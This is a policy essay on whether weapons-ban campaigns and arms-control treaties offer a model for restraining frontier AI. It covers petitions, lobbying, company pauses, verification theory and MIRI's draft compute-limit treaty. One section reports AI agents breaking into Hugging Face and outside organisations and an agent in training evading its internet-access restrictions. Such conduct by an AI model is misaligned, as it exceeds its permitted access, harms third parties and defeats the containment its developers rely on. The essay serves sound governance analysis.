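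The threat of legal action helped advocates change OpenAI's plans. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for the non-profit that controlled it to give up control. Former employees, academics and charities appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and could have gone to court under existing law. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

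These cases concerned a contract, a customer and a corporate structure. None required a company to give up its main product, which is what many AI campaigners now demand.

### What the AI campaigns asked for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. They included ten Nobel laureates and, according to Digital Watch's *Global call grows for limits on risky AI uses*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* says the signatories wanted a binding international agreement in operation by the end of 2026. About a month before that deadline, governments had not begun negotiating one.

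The "Statement on Superintelligence" followed on 22 October 2025. More than 800 people signed it at first, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

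Executives who had described superintelligence as close, including Elon Musk, did not sign. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, told People Matters that he wanted the statement to give people "social permission" to talk about the subject. It may have done so, since politicians discussed a ban much more openly a year later, but so much else happened in AI in the meantime that the statement's effect is hard to isolate.

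The 29 September 2026 call for a global moratorium was the most demanding. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts asked governments to impose an immediate halt and companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. They also asked investors to pause financing and disclose how much they had at stake (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

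Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) prints the conditions for lifting the halt:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including the means to contain them and shut them down.
2. Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies and their executives are legally liable if they fail to prevent harm to people or the environment.
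4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
5. AI faces strict controls in critical sectors, including health and finance.

No developer is known to have stopped because of the call. Textron could stop making one bomb and go on making aeroplanes, but a company like Anthropic would have to give up most of its business. The demand on investors is also harder to meet than the one about cluster bombs, because anyone who sold shares in a leading AI company in 2026 would have found eager buyers. Disclosure is more realistic, because a pension fund can publish its holdings in AI companies and ask each company for its failed tests without waiting for other investors.

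### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI, the London group behind the proposed coalition against superintelligence, has also sought a national law. It began contacting British politicians in late 2024, with about three people working on this. According to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, by May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 125 lawmakers, including 93 members of the Westminster parliament, to sign a statement supporting binding rules for the most powerful AI. Nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians its staff met agreed to sign. Both assessors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

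The assessors compare ControlAI's campaign with eight others and rank it among the fastest. But it had the support of fewer than 50 MPs, or about 7%, far less than one of the eight, a campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. In that campaign, 412 MPs, or about 64%, signed a motion supporting the law, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The AI industry also had more access than ControlAI to the people who write government bills. The assessors count at least 530 meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters over five quarters, and about one for ControlAI.

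ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the group moved from raising awareness to asking for a ban as politicians learned more about the subject. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the group had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would prohibit systems able to seriously damage British security by displacing or disabling human authorities, and restrict the resources needed to build them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar bill in the United States.

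More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government also rejected a separate proposal for powers to shut down AI in an emergency. A spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not prevent their development elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

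ControlAI has obtained debates, amendments and a bill, which is a lot for three people, but it has not obtained a legal duty on developers. Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in parliament, welcomed this in an interview with Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* But Burnham had reasons other than the campaign to take AI more seriously.

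Advocates have had more success with narrower laws. California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in 2024 after several large developers opposed it. Advocacy groups then sponsored SB 53, which he signed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike a petition, the law is backed by fines. CIVICUS also credits Brazilian groups with winning legislation stronger than the self-regulation that companies preferred. Its report may overstate campaigners' success, since it also credits them with success in advocating a UN ban on autonomous weapons, which governments have not adopted.

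### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison. The number of signatories soon passed 1,300.

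The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, including ways to govern it. They did not ask their employers to slow down. The newsletter writer thezvi, who strongly supported the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was about preparing for future coordination. When the chief executive signs, a letter of this kind looks more like company lobbying than a staff revolt.

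Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why even worried executives wanted the government involved. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. If executives believe this, a campaign that persuades them of the danger will get them to support a rule that binds every company, but not to change what their own company does.

The US government had already slowed companies down more than any petition had. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. Fortune (2026) reported that American officials' concerns also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers.

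### Pauses after the companies' own incidents

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused more training in September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations. These pauses delayed work and cost money, and they resembled part of what campaigners had wanted. But the companies had learned that they could not reliably contain their own systems, which gave them enough reason to stop and fix them even without pressure from campaigners.

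Outsiders helped expose the failures. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. El Cronista's *UN* reports that campaigners who met in New York in September said independent researchers had discovered some of the summer's breaches. Without public disclosure, OpenAI could have fixed the problem quietly, and its customers and regulators would have had less reason to ask questions.

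Employees probably influenced Amodei's call for companies to "pace the frontier". In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei made his call three days later, amid the outcry, as The Straits Times reported in *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

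Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coxon and Hubinger more likely affected the timing of Amodei's promises than their content, because three days is a short time to devise such a policy and Amodei had already signed the employees' letter in July. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls to slow down, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

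On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX", so the companies were not responding to government pressure for strict rules. They may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make binding rules less likely.

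Outsiders can check some of these commitments much better than others.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Almost nothing | Whether the work stopped, and what continued |
| Delaying a release | Whether the model is on sale | Whether the company uses it internally |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish | What the company withheld from them |
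| The White House accord | Whether a company names an auditor and a committee | How thorough the audit is |

The promise about evaluators could be the most useful, because people inside the company could check the other promises, but much depends on the contract. If evaluators need the company's permission to publish, or the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, the public gets little more than the company's own word. The landmine researchers read invoices in a court file, which did not require Alliant's permission. AI campaigners rarely have a comparable source, although incident reports under SB 53 or the European Commission's requests for information may eventually provide one.

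### What would count as evidence of influence

There is strong evidence that a campaign influenced a company if the company makes a costly change that it had first refused and that its competitors did not make. The cost matters because companies readily promise to give up things they do not want. The earlier refusal suggests that something changed its leaders' minds. If competitors in the same position do not change, a shared cause such as a new law or a fall in demand is a less likely explanation.

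Google's decision on Project Maven meets all three conditions, though Google later dropped its wider promise on weapons. Motorola gave up little by making its promise. Textron had resisted for years, but its orders were already falling. The White House accord does not meet all three conditions because rival companies signed it together. The training pauses followed failures that would have worried OpenAI and Anthropic even without a campaign.

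The conditions are strict enough to exclude a campaign that moved the whole industry at once. If advocates persuaded Congress to require outside evaluators, every developer would have to accept them, so no company's conduct would differ from the others'. Drafts of the law and records of who opposed it would then be better evidence than the companies' conduct. Internal emails or sworn testimony could also show that executives changed a decision because of a campaign, even when several companies made the same change.

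Meta could provide a good test. Suppose it refused to let evaluators publish without its approval, then agreed after its employees and shareholders objected, while its rivals kept their right to approve reports. Meta's reversal would be hard to explain without the campaign. The evidence would be even stronger if the evaluators then published a report that delayed a model Meta wanted to sell.

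## Whether frontier AI resembles the weapons that were restrained

Campaigners for limits on AI have taken most of their methods from campaigns against weapons. But frontier AI is not mainly a weapon, since companies sell it to hospitals, banks and software firms as well as armies. The successful weapons campaigns are a good guide only if AI resembles those weapons in the ways that made agreement possible.

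The table shows the weapons roughly as they were when governments negotiated the bans.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to those who hold it | Modest for most armies | Mainly to deter gas attacks | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Low; hardly any army had them | High for companies and armies |
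| Civilian uses | None | Many for the ingredients | Medicine and farming use the same methods | Many for lasers, none for this design | Most office work and much science |
| Producers | More than 50 countries | A few governments, though many firms make the ingredients | A few governments | A few makers of prototypes | A handful of companies, nearly all in two countries |
| Ease of detection | Small and easy to hide | Inspectors must enter factories | Very hard | Fairly easy to tell from civilian lasers | Large data centres are visible, but what they do is not |
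| Visible victims | Many, mostly civilians | Soldiers in the First World War, Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s | Few that the public knew of | Almost none | Some, from hacking and abusive images |
| First proposal to treaty | 5 years from the start of the campaign, 23 from the first talks | About 25 years | 4 years | 9 years | No treaty at least three years after the first proposals |

Frontier AI has fewer producers than the weapons that were restrained, which should make it easier to restrain, but it is also more valuable and has more civilian uses. Its harms are harder to photograph than landmine injuries, a problem that the campaign against autonomous weapons already has. Governments did ban blinding lasers when there were almost no victims. However, a campaign can probably succeed without visible victims if the weapon is worth little to its owners, and AI is worth a great deal to the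 companies and governments that have it.

The treaties on biological weapons and blinding lasers took much less time to negotiate than the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because neither included inspections. Rivals that agreed to limit AI would want inspections.

### When inspectors learn too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who can detect cheating on an arms agreement may also learn how to attack the country they inspect. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. Governments often explain the lack of an agreement by saying that the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a country that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in.

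An invented example, simplified from their model, shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose a secret weapons project costs a country 2 units of value and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 100. Cheating then brings an average gain of 8. Keeping the agreement is worth 20, which the country loses if the new weapon works and becomes known, or if inspectors find the project first. If inspectors have no chance of finding it, the expected loss is only 2, so cheating is worthwhile. If they have a one-in-three chance, the expected loss rises to 8 and cancels the gain. If the most thorough inspections the country can safely allow have only a one-in-five chance of finding the project, no agreement will hold.

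In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

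Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. They can't prove this, since some American officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials feared what inspections would expose.

Inspecting an AI data centre could create the same problem. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run might also see a company's code, its customers' data, or a security weakness that would help a spy steal the model.

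### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend this argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets when armies and businesses use the technology widely. They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

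| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and laser weapons: agreements without inspections |
| They are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

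They call the last combination the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into it. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what the Soviet ones were for. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit therefore needed no inspectors. Later spacecraft could approach and dock with a satellite, so the same craft could repair it or sabotage it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators often asked to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless.

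Inspections might have settled the matter, but by then both sides' armed forces relied on satellites for surveillance and targeting, and businesses were starting to depend on them too. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that what inspectors learned could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone, because an army's system may look just like a company's from the outside, and armies and companies will both use AI for almost everything. This is also a problem for Finland's president and others who want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1967 West German officials feared that the agency's inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry. But they could accept inspections, because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks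 or car factories. Inspectors at a large data centre could learn much more, because it may serve thousands of companies and several government departments at once.

The study's forecast is less certain than it sounds, because only five technologies fell in the dead zone and one of them, biotechnology, got a treaty, although it had no inspectors. The study also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI falls into that category.

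More importantly, the theory assumes that governments want to stop military uses and leave civilian ones alone. If they limited all very powerful models, inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the years between the world wars, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks but would have meant giving up cars and lorries. A general limit on AI would likewise restrict civilian uses.

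### Whether only unimportant weapons get banned

The bans on landmines, blinding lasers and biological weapons mostly fit the claim, often made by sceptics, that governments ban only the weapons they hardly need, but two agreements between great powers do not.

Battleships were among the most important weapons of their time, yet the naval powers limited them in 1922 and again in 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections.

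In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on vehicles, so satellites could not reliably count them. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until their own government realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. They later designed a sensor, for use at a single Soviet missile plant, that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also became less afraid of inspections once they decided their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political changes such as a new leader can make rivals more willing to take this kind of risk.

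So great powers do sometimes give up weapons they value, if a rival does the same and each can check on the other. Both superpowers also had other missiles that could reach many of the same targets. But there is no clear case of a great power abandoning a weapon it valued highly because smaller states had banned it. The sceptics' claim is too strong as a general rule, but it describes past bans made without the great powers quite well.

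A weapon may also seem unimportant only in hindsight, after governments have given it up. Biological weapons had proved deadly in American trials, and many generals defended landmines into the 1990s. A fair test of a weapon's importance would use what officials wrote about it before anyone proposed a ban. Even then, a weapon's value cannot explain every success or failure of restraint. Vaynman and Volpe point out that both superpowers saw the danger of an anti-satellite arms race and still could not agree to stop it.

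### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the hardest test of whether a ban can work without the great powers, because its supporters used the landmine strategy against the weapons those powers value most. Governments adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. It forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

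By December 2026, 75 countries had joined the treaty and another 26 had signed without ratifying. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had signed or joined. WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December. Forty-six countries attended as observers.

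The conference agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering help. It put off creating a trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. It also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they add AI to their command systems.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just extended its compensation law. The timing fits her claim but does not prove it, and neither country gave up any weapons.

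The ban treaty has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) quotes the president of the UN General Assembly as saying that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total will probably grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The ban has not given them enough reason to agree on new limits, though it did not cause the old ones to lapse.

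Campaigners have had slightly more success with investors. The Dutch group PAX and the nuclear campaign counted about a quarter fewer financial institutions backing the manufacturers in early 2025 than in 2021. Some funds cite the treaty when they exclude these companies. But governments buy nuclear weapons with tax money, so manufacturers keep their main customers even when pension funds divest.

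If countries without frontier developers banned frontier AI, the result would probably be much the same. Those countries would give up little by complying, while the developers continued their work.

### Why AI could be easier to limit, and why it could be harder

Restraining AI has some advantages over nuclear disarmament. Few companies build the most capable models or make the chips those models need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research it would restrict.

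A nuclear weapon mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, at least until that country retaliates, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm its developer's own country first. A government might therefore want limits on AI for its own protection, if its leaders believe the risk is serious. The draft treaty cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A president who agrees with the other 62% may decide that losing the race to a rival is the greater danger.

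Some AI developers have also asked for a slower pace, whereas the companies that made landmine parts never asked for a ban on mines. The chemical industry supported the ban on chemical weapons, but that treaty didn't restrict its ordinary business. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the AI companies' main product, and executives who support a slowdown in general may object to a draft that sets numerical limits.

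AI companies have a lot to lose from restraint, as Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation shows. Ordinary users would object too, because millions of people would notice if the next model never came, whereas hardly anyone outside an army missed landmines.

The computing needed to train a model of any given ability also falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that MIRI's researchers cite. Some inventions bring larger savings. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress. A few companies may therefore lead the field now, but many more could reach today's level within several years.

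Treaties are slow to negotiate compared with the pace of AI progress. The research organisation METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's 2026 figures put this at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can reliably measure, for Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later. Even the ban on biological weapons, one of the quicker treaties, took more than three years to negotiate.

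The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can handle was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold in 14 months, the time between Canada's invitation and the signing of the landmine treaty. If negotiators agreed on a limit for AI at the start of such a process, it might be out of date by the end.

### What inspectors would have to check

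MIRI's draft treaty limits AI training whatever its purpose, so it avoids having to distinguish military from civilian models. Checking it would involve several steps:

1. Governments find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and informants, and track new ones from the factory.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
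3. Nobody may use more than 10^24 computing operations to train a model. Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 must ask permission.
4. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility examine the code and data, check that the developer uses only approved methods, and give written consent before training starts. Either country can refuse.
5. Governments restrict research that would make AI more capable or harder to monitor, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

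The upper limit is strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used about four times as much computing as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

The limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the upper limit on training, so a developer could not quickly train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. But if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, the allowance would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. After that, governments would have to worry about home computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although a new training method is much easier to hide than a data centre.

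Governments would already have trouble with the first step. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million, so inspectors who are supposed to notice a group of 17 chips would not know how many to look for.

The fourth step raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, since Chinese inspectors would have access to American companies' code and data, and American inspectors would have the same access in China. The draft tries to protect these secrets by supervising the inspectors, logging what they look at and forbidding them to take data away, but they could still remember useful ideas. MIRI acknowledges in the draft that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers over computing and research.

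It would also let the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, which is much faster than amending an ordinary treaty. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Advocates can still learn from the weapons treaties to start preparing early, as happened with the monitoring of nuclear tests. Middle powers could also offer to carry out the inspections. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could help if it reported whether a country was complying and kept everything else secret. After the inspections in Iraq, though, each great power would want to be sure that the other had not infiltrated the inspectors.

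The ban on blinding lasers suggests starting with narrow rules. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with AI, because governments may be unable to check what AI systems other states have. For instance, governments could agree not to use AI to attack hospitals. They would have a good chance of noticing an attack, though they might not know who was behind it. Such a rule may be enough for cyberattacks, but it works only after the damage is done, so it would not help against an AI that nobody could stop.

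A popular product is harder to stigmatize when most of the harm that campaigners fear has not happened. AI campaigners also need different arguments. According to *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons pressed academic experts to drop their arguments about arms races and global security, which they thought had less emotional appeal. AI campaigners would lose a lot by dropping those arguments, because the danger to a great power's own security is the best reason they can give it to accept limits.

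Better verification would make the comparison with weapons more hopeful. The most useful finding would be that a device can show whether chips are training a new model or only running an existing one, without revealing anything else. Such a device would do for data centres what the sensor did for the missile plant. MIRI's researchers say these tools are still at an early stage and that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. In a convincing test, American and Chinese experts would each try to fool the device and publish how often they succeeded.

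Governments could also test whether they can find hidden chips. One country could conceal several data centres on its own territory and invite a partner's intelligence agency to look for them. If the agency found nearly all of them, a limit on large training runs would look much more realistic. If it missed thousands of chips, neither great power would have much reason to trust the other's declarations.

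Frontier AI would look harder to restrain if it turned out that developers can train frontier models on many small groups of chips in different places, or with far fewer chips than they use now. Inspectors could then no longer rely on finding large data centres. The number of producers would probably also grow, and AI would lose its main advantage for restraint over the older weapons, which is that so few producers make it.
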